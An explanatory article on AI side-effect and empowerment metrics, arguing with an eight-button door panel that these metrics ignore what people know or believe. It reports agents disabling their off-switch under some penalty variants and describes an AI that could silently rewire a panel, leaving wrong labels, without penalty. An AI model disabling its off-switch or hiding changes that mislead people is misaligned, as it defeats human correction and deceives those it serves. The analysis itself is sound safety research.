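# Why empowerment and reachable-state metrics ignore what humans know and believe

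## What does it mean for a measure of options to ignore knowledge?

An option measure is a formula that scores how many different outcomes an agent (a person, animal, robot or computer program) could bring about from its present situation. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly uses three kinds. Empowerment comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication, and scores how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. Reachability scores whether, and how quickly, an agent can get from one state of the world to another. Attainable utility scores how well an agent could do at a given goal if it tried. Some researchers have proposed that AI systems should preserve or raise these scores for the people they work with.

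A measure ignores knowledge when its value stays the same whatever the person knows or believes. The standard forms of all three measures do this when an AI uses them to score a person. They score what the person could bring about by always finding the right action, so a door that opens adds to the score even if the person does not know it opens. Such measures respond to an older problem, that designers do not know how to write down what people want.

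### Why designers want a measure that needs no goals

Designers usually tell a learning system what to do through a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. Reward functions are easy to get wrong. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks an expensive machine while finishing its job because its reward function omits something. The designers can correct the reward function, but the machine stays broken, and the factory can no longer make any product that requires it.

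Longer instructions help only to a limited extent. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that listing every disruption a robot should avoid takes a lot of human work and is unlikely to keep up as environments grow more varied. Rules in ordinary language, such as "do no harm", are also hard to apply. Lawyers still argue over what counts as harm, and Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, doubt that a robot could apply such a rule at all, because its sensors give it a very different world from ours. People may also be unable to list everything they value, as when King Midas asked for gold and forgot to mention that he also wanted to eat. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), most human values are implicit, meaning that people rely on them without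 being aware of it.

An AI could instead try to infer a person's goal from what the person does. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested how this fails. It placed a simulated person in the middle of a grid, with a heavy block on each of the four sides. An assistant could see the person and move the blocks, but did not know which square the person was trying to reach. When the assistant had two candidate squares and one was the true goal, the person reached it in all 100 trials. Success fell to 50 per cent when every square was a candidate, and to 55 per cent when there were two candidates and both were wrong. In the failed trials, the assistant had pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue.

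Du and colleagues also ran an assistant that had no list of goals and tried only to increase the number of distinct positions in which the person and the blocks could end up. With this assistant the person always reached the goal, but took 4.8 steps on average, against 2.57 for goal inference with a short and correct list. In an easier layout, with the person in a corner behind two blocks, the gap in success was much smaller, and even the badly informed kinds of goal inference succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time. In this experiment, then, counting options worked better when the list of possible goals was long or wrong, and goal inference worked better otherwise. The simulated person always headed straight for the goal, so the simulation did not include people who fail to notice that a path is clear.

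Heitzig and Potham (2026) make the newest version of the case in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They hold that human goals change and that behaviour does not reveal them uniquely, and they design an AI that neither knows nor estimates what a particular person currently wants. Their "working hypothesis" is that such an AI would be both safe and useful, which they have so far explored by proof and argument in stylised situations.

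One reason to protect options when goals are unknown is that they may serve many purposes that have not yet come up. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. Economists have a related argument. Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, staying able to act differently once new information arrives has a positive value, which they called quasi-option value (recounted in *Metis AI*, 2026). This argument relies on a decision-maker who will learn something and act on it. A corkscrew is of little use to someone who has never seen one and thinks it is an ornament.

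Turner and colleagues apply the idea to AI by assuming that different goals overlap. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. If goals overlap in this way, a system that protects its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also protect its ability to pursue the right one, even though nobody has specified it. In their small simulated grids, protecting as few as five randomly generated goals could be enough to keep the agent from causing side effects that no one had told it about. We can't tell from grids of that size whether goals overlap in the same way in a city or an economy.

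The same reasoning appears in discussions of very capable AI, where a mistake about goals could be enormous and permanent. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay on what society should aim for as machines overtake human ability, observes that past generations were confident about the perfect society and wrong in ways their descendants found obvious. A teenager who does not know what to do in life can still know that a good education keeps options open. The essay therefore lists "preserving optionality" among the conditions that would let a society steer itself well.

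To optimise for keeping people's options open, a machine needs a numerical measure of those options so that it can compare one action with another. Krakovna and colleagues use two household examples to show why a ban on all irreversible acts is too blunt. A robot crossing a room should walk around a vase, since breaking it saves only a moment, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban that protected the vase would also rule out the omelette. Designers can instead subtract a penalty proportional to the options lost. If they choose a sensible weight, the reward for the omelette can exceed the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the reward for saving a moment does not exceed the penalty for breaking the vase. Du and colleagues similarly add the person's option score to the assistant's reward.

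These proposals differ in whose options they score. Turner and colleagues, like Krakovna and colleagues, score what the AI can still do, and people benefit indirectly. Salge and Polani, Du and colleagues, and Heitzig and Potham score what the person can do. When a machine scores its own options, it uses much the same model of the world as it does to choose its actions, so it will usually know how to take the options it counts. When it scores a person's options, it still uses its own model, but the person chooses the actions and may have a quite different picture of the situation.

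### States, actions and what an agent can see

Nearly all of this work describes the world in the same few terms, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard account of them. A state describes how things stand at one moment, in as much detail as the model contains. An action is something the agent can do. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each situation. A goal is commonly defined either as a reward function or, more simply, as the set of states in which the agent counts as having got what it wanted, as in Heitzig and Potham. The simpler definition is enough for now.

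Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the terms with a corridor of four squares. The third square from the left is the goal and has a star on it, and the other three look alike. The agent has two actions, east and west. Each works with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the agent the opposite way, and an agent that runs into the end of the corridor stays where it is. If the agent always knows its square, the best policy is to go east from the first two squares and west from the fourth.

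Now suppose the agent sees only whether there is a star beneath it. This is partial observability, in which an agent must act after seeing only part of the state. The corridor and the agent's motor are unchanged, but the agent can no longer follow the obvious policy, because that policy requires different actions in squares the agent cannot tell apart. Without a memory, it has to treat all three blank squares alike. If it starts at the far right and always goes east, it will keep running into the wall until a faulty move happens to carry it back onto the star.

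An agent with memory can do better by keeping a belief state, which is a probability for each state it might be in, and revising it after every move. If the agent is equally likely to start in any of the three blank squares, then goes east and sees no star, the probabilities become 10 per cent for the first square and 45 per cent each for the second and fourth. After another move east, still with no star, the probability for the fourth square rises to about 74 per cent, and west becomes the better move.

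This calculation assumes that the agent is uncertain about where it is but right about how the corridor is laid out and how it works. An agent wrongly convinced that the star was at the far left would revise its probabilities just as carefully but walk the wrong way. The next example therefore separates ignorance from error, with one person for each.

### A panel with eight buttons

A panel on a wall has eight buttons, each of which opens a different one of eight closed doors. The panel stops working after one press. A person standing in front of it wants one particular door open, and which door that is varies from person to person and from day to day.

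The state consists of the wiring (which button opens which door) and which doors are open. There are eight actions. Eight buttons can be wired to eight doors in 40,320 ways, but once the wiring is fixed, each press opens its door with certainty. A person needs a policy that lists the right button for each of the eight doors they might want to open.

The informed person has this list and gets the wanted door every time.

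The uninformed person sees eight blank buttons and considers all 40,320 ways of wiring them to the doors equally likely. Whichever button they press, they have a one in eight chance of opening the door they want. Someone facing a safe without the combination has the same problem, but is much less likely to guess correctly.

The misinformed person trusts the label on each button, but somebody has shuffled the labels so that all of them are wrong. This person presses the button labelled with the door they want, and a different door opens every time. Pressing a button at random would work better, and choosing at random among the other buttons would work better still, succeeding one time in seven.

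The three people have identical physical options, since they face the same buttons and wiring, and every door they might want has a button that opens it. A record of which doors opened would not distinguish them either. If the wanted door varies evenly over many days and the uninformed person presses buttons at random, each of the eight doors opens about equally often for all three. They differ in how often the door that opens is the one they wanted.

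The limit of one press stops people from learning by trial. Kaelbling and colleagues note that every action generally both changes the world and gives the agent information. With unlimited presses, the uninformed person could map the whole panel by trying seven buttons and working out the eighth by elimination, and the misinformed person would discover that something was wrong after the first press. With a single press, the information comes too late to use. Many real choices allow more than one try, so the panel shows the effect of knowledge at its strongest.

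Du and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot controls several doors for a person whose destination it does not know. Opening all of them would add nothing over opening two, because one door is too small for the person and another leads to the same place as a door already counted. The score thus accounts for the person's size and where the doors lead, but it has no term for whether the person knows where they lead.

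One could defend that omission. A false label is easier to correct than a bricked-up doorway, so it makes some sense to protect the doorways first and leave explanations for later. The uninformed person is also clearly better off than someone whose panel is dead. But suppose an AI rewires the panel overnight and leaves the old, previously correct labels in place. It has turned an informed person into a misinformed one. If the measure assigns both the same score, an AI told only to preserve that score would have no reason to leave the wiring alone or to mention the change.

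Asking people how much control they think they have is not enough either. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish between the control an agent could have in principle, the control it believes it has, and what it can actually do. At the panel, everyone has the same control in principle, and the informed and misinformed people are equally confident.

The remaining questions are whether and how an option measure's formula could be changed to distinguish the three people, and what disadvantages the change would have. Much of the appeal of these measures was that they did not require information about what a person knows or believes.

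## How do empowerment, reachability and attainable utility count options?

Researchers first devised these measures to score an agent's own options. Empowerment came from work on animals and robots in 2005. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation followed in 2018 and 2019 as ways to keep an AI from doing damage while it works. Of the three, researchers later used only empowerment to score people's options.

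### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, wanted a single score for ranking the situations any animal or robot might be in, whatever its body or task. They argued that more sugar helps a bacterium, higher social status helps a chimpanzee, and more money helps a person because each gives them more options. They also cited the board game Othello, where strategy improved sharply once players learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them.

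Two actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results on different occasions, so simply counting actions would not work. Klyubin and colleagues instead borrowed from the mathematics of communication, in which a sender puts a signal into a noisy channel and a receiver tries to work out what it was. They treated the agent's action as the signal and a later reading of its sensor as what the receiver gets. On this view, an agent has a lot of influence if someone who saw only the later reading could tell which action the agent had taken.

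The calculation starts from entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here S is the outcome, s runs over its possible values, and p(s) is the probability of each value. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits. Mutual information, written I, is the amount by which uncertainty about the outcome falls once we know the action A:

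I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

The term H(S | A) is the average uncertainty about S that remains after we learn the action. If a lamp flickers at random regardless of the switch, knowing the switch's position does not help predict the lamp, so the mutual information is 0. If the switch works and the person leaves it on half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit.

Mutual information depends on the agent's habits, though. For a person who never touches a working switch it is 0, because the switch position never varies. Empowerment removes this dependence by taking the channel capacity, which is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

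Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here p(a) is the probability that the agent takes each action, and the maximum is taken over every possible set of these probabilities. Salge and colleagues state the assumption that the agent is "free to act" and that no existing strategy restricts it. The working switch therefore gives 1 bit of empowerment even to the person who never touches it.

One action is often too few to show what options a situation offers, so Klyubin and colleagues let the agent take n actions in a row and read the sensor once at the end. The formula stays the same, but A now stands for the whole sequence and S for that final reading. One of the earliest demonstrations used a maze in which an agent could move to any of four neighbouring squares or stay put. This gives 3,125 sequences of five actions, but many end on the same square. In the middle of a large empty floor they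 lead to 61 different squares, and in a corner to only 21.

When every action has one certain result, as in the maze, empowerment depends only on how many outcomes the agent can reach. Knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the result, so H(S | A) is 0 and the mutual information equals H(S). That entropy is largest, at log₂ k, when the agent reaches each of its k possible outcomes equally often, so doubling the number of outcomes adds one bit. The agent in the maze therefore has about 5.9 bits of empowerment in the middle of the floor and 4.4 bits in the corner.

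Noise lowers empowerment. In Kaelbling and colleagues' corridor of four squares, a step east or west goes the wrong way one time in ten. A single step has two possible outcomes, so its empowerment would be 1 bit if the motor were reliable, but the errors reduce it to about 0.53 bits. Most noisy cases have no short formula, so researchers usually calculate empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions, then repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions with the most distinctive outcomes until the value settles.

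The figure of 0.53 bits is calculated using the agent's final square as the outcome. Klyubin and colleagues instead used what the agent can sense, which can give a different answer. Suppose the agent is on the leftmost square and can detect only whether there is a star beneath it. It will see a blank square whether it moves or not, so its one-step empowerment is 0. They chose this definition deliberately, writing that a neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire, but if you never perceive the effect, you will never know that you have this control. Later work on helping people mostly uses the state of the world instead of the sensor reading.

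The original version also fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, so the agent cannot react to what happens along the way. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use a closed-loop version, in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far and the outcome is the entire path through the states. This version never gives a lower value than the original, because plans that ignore what happens along the way are still permitted. They state that the best plan in the formula is used only to score a situation and is "not a model of what the human will do".

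An agent that seeks empowerment calculates the empowerment of each state it could move to next and goes to the one with the highest. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent near a cliff. The agent may prefer a place from which it could jump, because jumping is one more option, but it will not jump if the fall would break it. If its footing is unreliable, it will keep a little further from the edge. Agents of this kind have balanced pendulums and stabilised a simulated bicycle without being given those goals. The bicycle agent stays upright because an upright bicycle can go in more directions than a fallen one.

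The idea that high-empowerment states also help with tasks that come up later, which Salge and colleagues named the "AI Empowerment Hypothesis", was long a conjecture. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves part of it. In a world with a finite number of states, high empowerment guarantees an agent some minimum ability to adapt to a goal it learns only later, provided that the goal comes from a distribution that favours no outcomes over others. Without that condition, a highly empowered state can be of no help at all. The guarantee can also fail in worlds where states vary continuously. Since people care far more about some outcomes than others, the theorem does not settle whether empowerment helps with their goals.

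### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues needed a way to tell how much damage an AI had done. Earlier methods checked whether a robot could still return to the state in which it began. Such a test treats all irreversible changes alike, so that a robot which has already broken one vase loses nothing by breaking ninety-nine more. They replaced it with a comparison across every state in the model, beginning with a definition of how easily an agent can get from state x to state y:

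R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

Here π is a policy, N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and E is the average over chance events. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes slow routes count for less. With γ at 0.99, a value used in the experiments, a state the agent is certain to reach in three steps has a reachability of about 0.97, and a state it can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ at 1, speed no longer matters, and R is the probability of ever reaching y under the best policy.

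The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, which represents how things would otherwise have been:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

For each of the n states y, the formula calculates how reachable y is from the baseline minus how reachable it is from the current state. If the result is negative, because y is easier to reach from the current state, the formula replaces it with 0. It then averages the results over all n states, multiplies the average by a weight, and subtracts that from the agent's reward.

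Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in a small grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right, and the agent could later push it back, though the agent would then be on the other side of the box. Neither push allows an exact return to the start, so the older test, which checks only for such a return, gave both the maximum penalty, and the agent took the short route. Relative reachability gave the corner push a larger penalty because that push rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else, so the agent took the longer route.

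The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one test, a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent took it off the belt because eating the sushi is irreversible. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never did anything, the agent can have a reason to undo its own work. In another example, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt, then put the vase back because it would have broken in the baseline world.

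Their preferred baseline, stepwise inaction, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had acted exactly as it did until its last step and then done nothing. This baseline avoided both faults. To catch delayed damage, they also project the actual and baseline states forward with the agent idle and compare them at each step. But doing nothing can be harmful. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee over the seats doesn't reduce reachability compared with the baseline.

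Relative reachability accounts for which outcomes an agent has lost, while empowerment depends only on how many outcomes the agent can tell apart and how reliably it can bring them about. If a robot replaces the sushi with a vase, some possible futures are lost and others are gained, so empowerment may not change. Tracking specific outcomes requires a calculation for every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues considered impractical in anything larger than a small grid.

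### Attainable utility preservation

The source of the factory-robot example, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), replaced states with goals. The designer gives the agent its main reward function R and a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random and need have nothing to do with the task. For each auxiliary function i, the agent learns a quantity Qᵢ(s, a). This is the total discounted reward it could expect under that function if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the method then takes three steps:

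Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

New reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The penalty sums how much the action would change the agent's ability to pursue each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. Dividing by the scale expresses this sum as a share of what the agent could attain anyway, and λ sets the weight of that share.

Suppose an agent that does nothing could still earn 10 on each of two auxiliary goals. Pushing a crate into a corner would leave it able to earn 10 on one and 4 on the other. The penalty of 6 is divided by the scale of 20 and multiplied by λ, so with λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the agent loses about 0.2 of a reward of 1. If going round the crate changes the two values only to 9.9 and 9.8, it loses about 0.01. The agent will go round unless the detour reduces its reward by more than the difference between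 these two losses. λ can't be set too high, however, because reaching the goal in these grids ended the episode and with it every chance to pursue the auxiliary goals. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task.

The vertical bars in the penalty mean that gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. If people are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing would leave it unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch would greatly increase what it could attain. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In their test, the version that penalised only losses disabled the switch, and so did relative reachability. The full method left the switch alone, but a simpler version that looked only one step ahead disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also hold an agent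 back from making desirable changes.

The full method passed all five tests in the paper, and relative reachability passed three. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five as well if it adopted their baseline and penalised gains, so the results do not show that goals are a better unit than states. Attainable utility becomes a kind of reachability if each auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for one particular state and 0 for all others. Goals are more practical to use because a designer can choose a small number of them and need not compare every pair of states.

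A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) showed in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that a single random auxiliary function was enough to prevent many side effects. They tested the method in SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated worlds based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring function in place of the Q-values and adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

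### Whose abilities the penalties measure

Both penalties measure the AI's own abilities, because the policy in R(x; y) is one the AI could follow and each Qᵢ is the reward the AI could earn. They protect people only indirectly, on the assumption that whatever harms people will usually also reduce what the AI can do.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Alex Turner why he measured what the robot loses when it breaks a vase, since the harm is that the vase's owner can no longer put it on the table. Turner replied that convenience was a big part of the reason, because designers already know what actions their robot can take, whereas a human's possible actions are hard to quantify. He also defended the robot's options as a proxy, arguing that if people can still correct the robot, and it can still do the right thing once corrected, there is a limit to how bad things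 can get from their point of view.

The argument requires that what the robot could achieve is roughly what people would value. Turner conceded that this does not always hold, since a robot might be able to consume more coffee per minute than its owner. A more serious mismatch occurs when a robot locks a cupboard and keeps the only key, because the robot keeps all its options while its owner can no longer open the cupboard. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also observes that attainable utility preservation protects "the agent's own options", and instead gives priority to a constraint on harm to the recipient.

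### Turning empowerment towards people

Salge and Polani dealt with the problem directly in 2017 by putting the person's actions into the formula. If Aₕ stands for the human's actions and Sₕ for what the human later senses, then:

Human empowerment = max over p(aₕ) of I(Aₕ; Sₕ)

The robot chooses actions that make the person's empowerment large. In one simulation, a laser beam bars the person's way but cannot hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam so the person can walk past, and low when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. If the person is nowhere near the beam, blocking it doesn't change the score, so the robot has no reason to do it. A second score, the channel capacity from the human's actions to the robot's sensor, rewards the robot for staying where the person can influence it and for reacting predictably.

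To add human empowerment to an assistant's reward, Du and colleagues had to estimate it. In their grid of blocks, they could simulate 1,000 sequences of moves and take the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. This was too slow for an assistant that had to learn alongside a real person, so in that case they simulated ten random sequences of actions and measured how widely the final positions varied. This rough substitute assumes that noise is low and much the same everywhere, because noise also spreads out the final positions without giving anyone more control.

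Twenty people played Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down between two flags. A software copilot could alter their commands but could not see the landing site. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one that also received the empowerment bonus, which had learned to steady the craft. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered without landing, because hovering kept many possible futures open. Players rated their control over the craft at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they asked.

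Both versions score what the person could do under the best choice of actions, or under random ones. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, switched to the person's actual behaviour. They call the result effective empowerment:

Effective empowerment = E[Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)]

At each time t, sₜ is the current state, aₜ is the action the human takes, and s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time, with near times more likely than distant ones. The discount factor γ gives less weight to later terms in the sum. The average E is taken over how the human and the assistant actually behave, with no maximum over what the human might do. This choice was largely practical, because an assistant can observe what people do but has no samples of what they would do if they were much more capable.

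Ji and colleagues distinguish ordinary or "potential" empowerment, which measures the options an agent has, from effective empowerment, which measures the options it uses. They trace the distinction to work by Capdepuy and illustrate it with a hiker. An agent that maximises potential empowerment climbs to the summit and stays there, because every trail is open from the top. An agent that maximises effective empowerment walks down a different trail each time.

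To estimate effective empowerment, Myers and colleagues compare two probabilities, the chance of a future state given the human's action and the chance of the same state when the action is unknown. If the first is larger, the action made that future more likely. The logarithm of their ratio, averaged over many actions and futures, is the mutual information. Calculating these probabilities directly is hopeless in a complicated world, so they train neural networks to produce three lists of numbers:

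- φ describes the current state together with the actions of the human and the assistant.
- φ′ describes the current state and the assistant's action, but leaves out the human's.
- ψ describes a future state.

Given a batch of situations and a batch of futures, the networks learn by contrastive training to match each situation with the future that followed it. After enough training, the dot product of φ and ψ gives the logarithm of how many times likelier a future is than usual. The dot product of φ′ and ψ gives the corresponding value without taking the human's action into account. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two, apart from a constant that does not affect what it learns.

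This worked in settings where the older method did not. On Du and colleagues' grid, the two methods did about equally well with two blocks, but with more blocks the older one did worse than an assistant that moved at random. In the cramped-room layout of Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, the new assistant scored 91 points, a random one 69 and the older method 5. Programs played the part of the humans in all these tests, and the one in Overcooked imitated a person's play.

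Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees a person a minimum average reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, that every state remains reachable, and that the person chooses better actions more often than worse ones. The last assumption requires the person to already have some idea of what the actions lead to.

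Since 2025, researchers have also applied these measures to language models. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) calculates effective empowerment from records of what agents do and uses it to measure their capability. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to people, using a coding assistant that fills in only the predictable parts of a program. Heitzig and Potham have replaced channel capacity with a score based on how likely a modelled person is to attain each of many possible goals.

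### What the measures give for the eight-button panel

With the panel's wiring fixed and one press allowed, nine states are possible: one with every door closed and eight with a single door open.

For empowerment, A is the button and S is the door that opens. Each button always opens its own door, so there are eight distinguishable outcomes and the capacity is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The person can see which door has opened, so the capacity is the same whether S is the state of the world or what the person senses.

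The formulas for the other two measures normally evaluate what the AI can do, so we have to put the person in the AI's place. With γ at 1, each of the eight open-door states has a reachability of 1 from the starting state, because some button leads to it. If an AI cut the power to the panel, all eight values would fall to 0 and the relative reachability penalty would be 8/9, or about 0.89, but if it shuffled the labels, the penalty would be 0. For attainable utility, we define one reward function per door, which equals 1 if that door opens and 0 otherwise. The best button for each function gives a reward of 1, so the attainable utility is 1 for every door.

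None of these calculations needed to know who was standing at the panel:

| | Informed person | Uninformed person | Misinformed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Reachable outcomes | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Attainable utility for each door | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| How often the wanted door opens | always | one time in eight | never |

Effective empowerment does depend on the person, but it does not distinguish these three either. If each door is equally likely to be the one wanted and the uninformed person presses buttons at random, all eight doors open equally often for each of the three. Because the button determines the door, each scores 3 bits. If the uninformed person instead always presses the top left button, their effective empowerment falls from 3 bits to 0, yet the door they want still opens one time in eight.

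## At which steps does the person's knowledge drop out?

The formulas leave out the person's knowledge at three steps. First, they use the true probabilities of each action's outcomes, whatever the person believes. Second, they take the best action or policy, whether or not the person could find it. Third, they compare physical states, so a change in what someone knows affects the score only if the state description includes that knowledge. A machine scoring its own options usually has the information it needs to take them, but a person may not, so the omission matters when a machine scores a person's options.

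### True probabilities instead of believed ones

Krakovna and colleagues calculate reachability one step at a time:

R(x; y) = γ × max over a of Σ p(z | x, a) R(z; y)

Here a is an action, z is a possible next state, and p(z | x, a) is the probability that taking a in state x leads to z. Suppose x is the panel with every door closed and y is the panel with door 5 open. Then one button leads to y with probability 1 and the other seven with probability 0. The formula has no term for a false belief about the buttons. Attainable utility has the same structure, with reward in place of arrival. Empowerment is a channel capacity, which Klyubin and colleagues noted in 2005 depends only on p(s | a), the probability of each outcome given each action.

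In practice, an AI has only its own best model of these probabilities, and Salge and Polani point out that gaps in the model lower empowerment just as real noise does. The score therefore depends on the AI's knowledge rather than the person's. If the AI has never seen the panel's wiring and averages over all the possibilities, each button seems to open each door one time in eight, so it gives even the informed person 0 bits. Once it has looked behind the panel, it gives even the uninformed person 3 bits.

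An early version of empowerment comes closer to accounting for what the agent knows. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, distinguished "objective" information about the state from "subjective" information, which is limited to what the agent has sensed. It follows, according to Salge and colleagues, that an agent with partial information about the current state has at least as much empowerment as one that knows nothing about it, and an agent that knows the state exactly has at least as much as either.

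The wiring is part of the panel's state, so this version distinguishes the informed person from the uninformed one. The capacity is 3 bits with full information about the wiring and 0 with none, because without that information we learn nothing about which door opened from knowing which button someone pressed.

The misinformed person is harder to deal with because this version still uses true probabilities, averaged over the states that fit what the person has sensed. Suppose every label is always wrong but otherwise random. Each button then opens one of the seven doors not named on its label, with equal probability, and the capacity is log₂ 8 − log₂ 7, or about 0.19 bits. The misinformed person never opens the door they want but still gets this score, because someone who knew the labels were wrong could make slight use of them. Wilson and colleagues use "subjective empowerment" for a stronger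 measure, calculated from what the agent believes its actions do, even if the belief is false.

When Salge and Polani applied empowerment to people, they used objective states for simplicity. Their robot needs a model of what the person can sense and do, but not of what the person believes.

The metric also leaves out what people know about the robot. In the version Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, the robot's actual policy is part of the channel, so the person's score counts every way of exploiting the robot's behaviour, even if the person doesn't know how the robot behaves. Heitzig and Potham conclude that a robot maximising capacity "would not model human beliefs" and would have no reason to make commitments. A promise is useful because it helps people plan, but this score is calculated as if they could plan just as well without one.

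### The best action, whether or not the person would find it

*Keep Your Options Open* describes measuring empowerment as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. This is a sensible way to find out what a body makes possible, but it also removes whatever the agent knew about using that body.

Reachability and attainable utility take the maximum over actions separately for each outcome or goal. This picks one button for door 1, another for door 2, and so on, which produces the list that only the informed person has. Both metrics then use that list to score everyone at the panel.

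Empowerment's maximum instead selects a single set of probabilities for the actions. At the panel, the best set gives all eight buttons equal probability. The uninformed person can press them equally often without help, but lacks the code. The theory behind channel capacity assumes that the sender and receiver have agreed beforehand on which signal stands for which message. To "send" an open door 5, a person has to know which button opens it. This also explains why effective empowerment was 3 bits for all three people. It measures how strongly their presses affect the doors, not whether the right door opens.

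Taking the maximum also leaves people's mistakes out of the score. According to Heitzig and Potham, a capacity-maximising robot would offer people as many options as possible, even if having more options made them choose badly more often. It would also have no reason to ask for confirmation before carrying out a command, since the score doesn't allow for commands given by mistake.

### Physical outcomes, and what the agent can sense

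If an AI explains the wiring to the uninformed person, their chance of opening the door they want rises from one in eight to certainty. All three scores stay the same because the doors and wires haven't changed. Destroying knowledge can affect a score, but only incidentally. If an AI burns the panel's manual, relative reachability counts the states in which the manual still exists as lost, but it would count just as many lost states if the AI burned a blank notebook.

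Empowerment was originally partly protected against this omission because its channel ended at the agent's own sensors. In their 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues reject a "god's eye view" of how much control an agent has. In their example, turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result if we look only at which page is showing, but someone who can feel which hand is moving can tell the two actions apart.

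Suppose the panel's eight doors are in another building and the person never learns which one opened. Empowerment is 3 bits if the outcome is the state of the world, but 0 if the outcome is what the person senses. Anyone who wants a measure of options to reflect what people can notice therefore has a good reason to return to the original definition, which uses what the person senses.

Restoring it would not help the uninformed person at the original panel, who can already see the doors. They press a button, door 5 opens, and they can tell that it was door 5 and not door 2, which is enough for 3 bits. But they get only one press, so they needed to know which button opens door 5 before they pressed one.

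The table sets out each measure's position on the three steps. "True" means true according to the model of whoever calculates the score.

| | Probabilities used | What the formula maximises over | What counts as an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | true | probabilities of actions | what the agent senses, or the state of the world |
| Reachability | true | policies, separately for each state | each state in the model |
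| Attainable utility | true | policies, separately for each goal | rewards for states and actions |
| Effective empowerment | true | nothing | later states of the world |

### Why relabelling the buttons costs nothing

We can write the panel as a grid with a row for each button and a column for each door, where each entry is the chance that the button opens the door. Rewiring the panel reorders the rows. Every way of choosing buttons before the change has a matching way afterwards that produces the same mutual information, so the capacity, which is the highest possible mutual information, stays the same. Reachability and attainable utility don't change either, because the largest of eight numbers doesn't depend on their order.

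An AI that protects any of these scores could therefore rewire every button overnight, or swap every label, without a penalty. However, if the state includes the labels' positions and the reachability formula discounts slow routes, moving the labels incurs a slight penalty because putting them back takes time. Correcting wrong labels would incur the same penalty.

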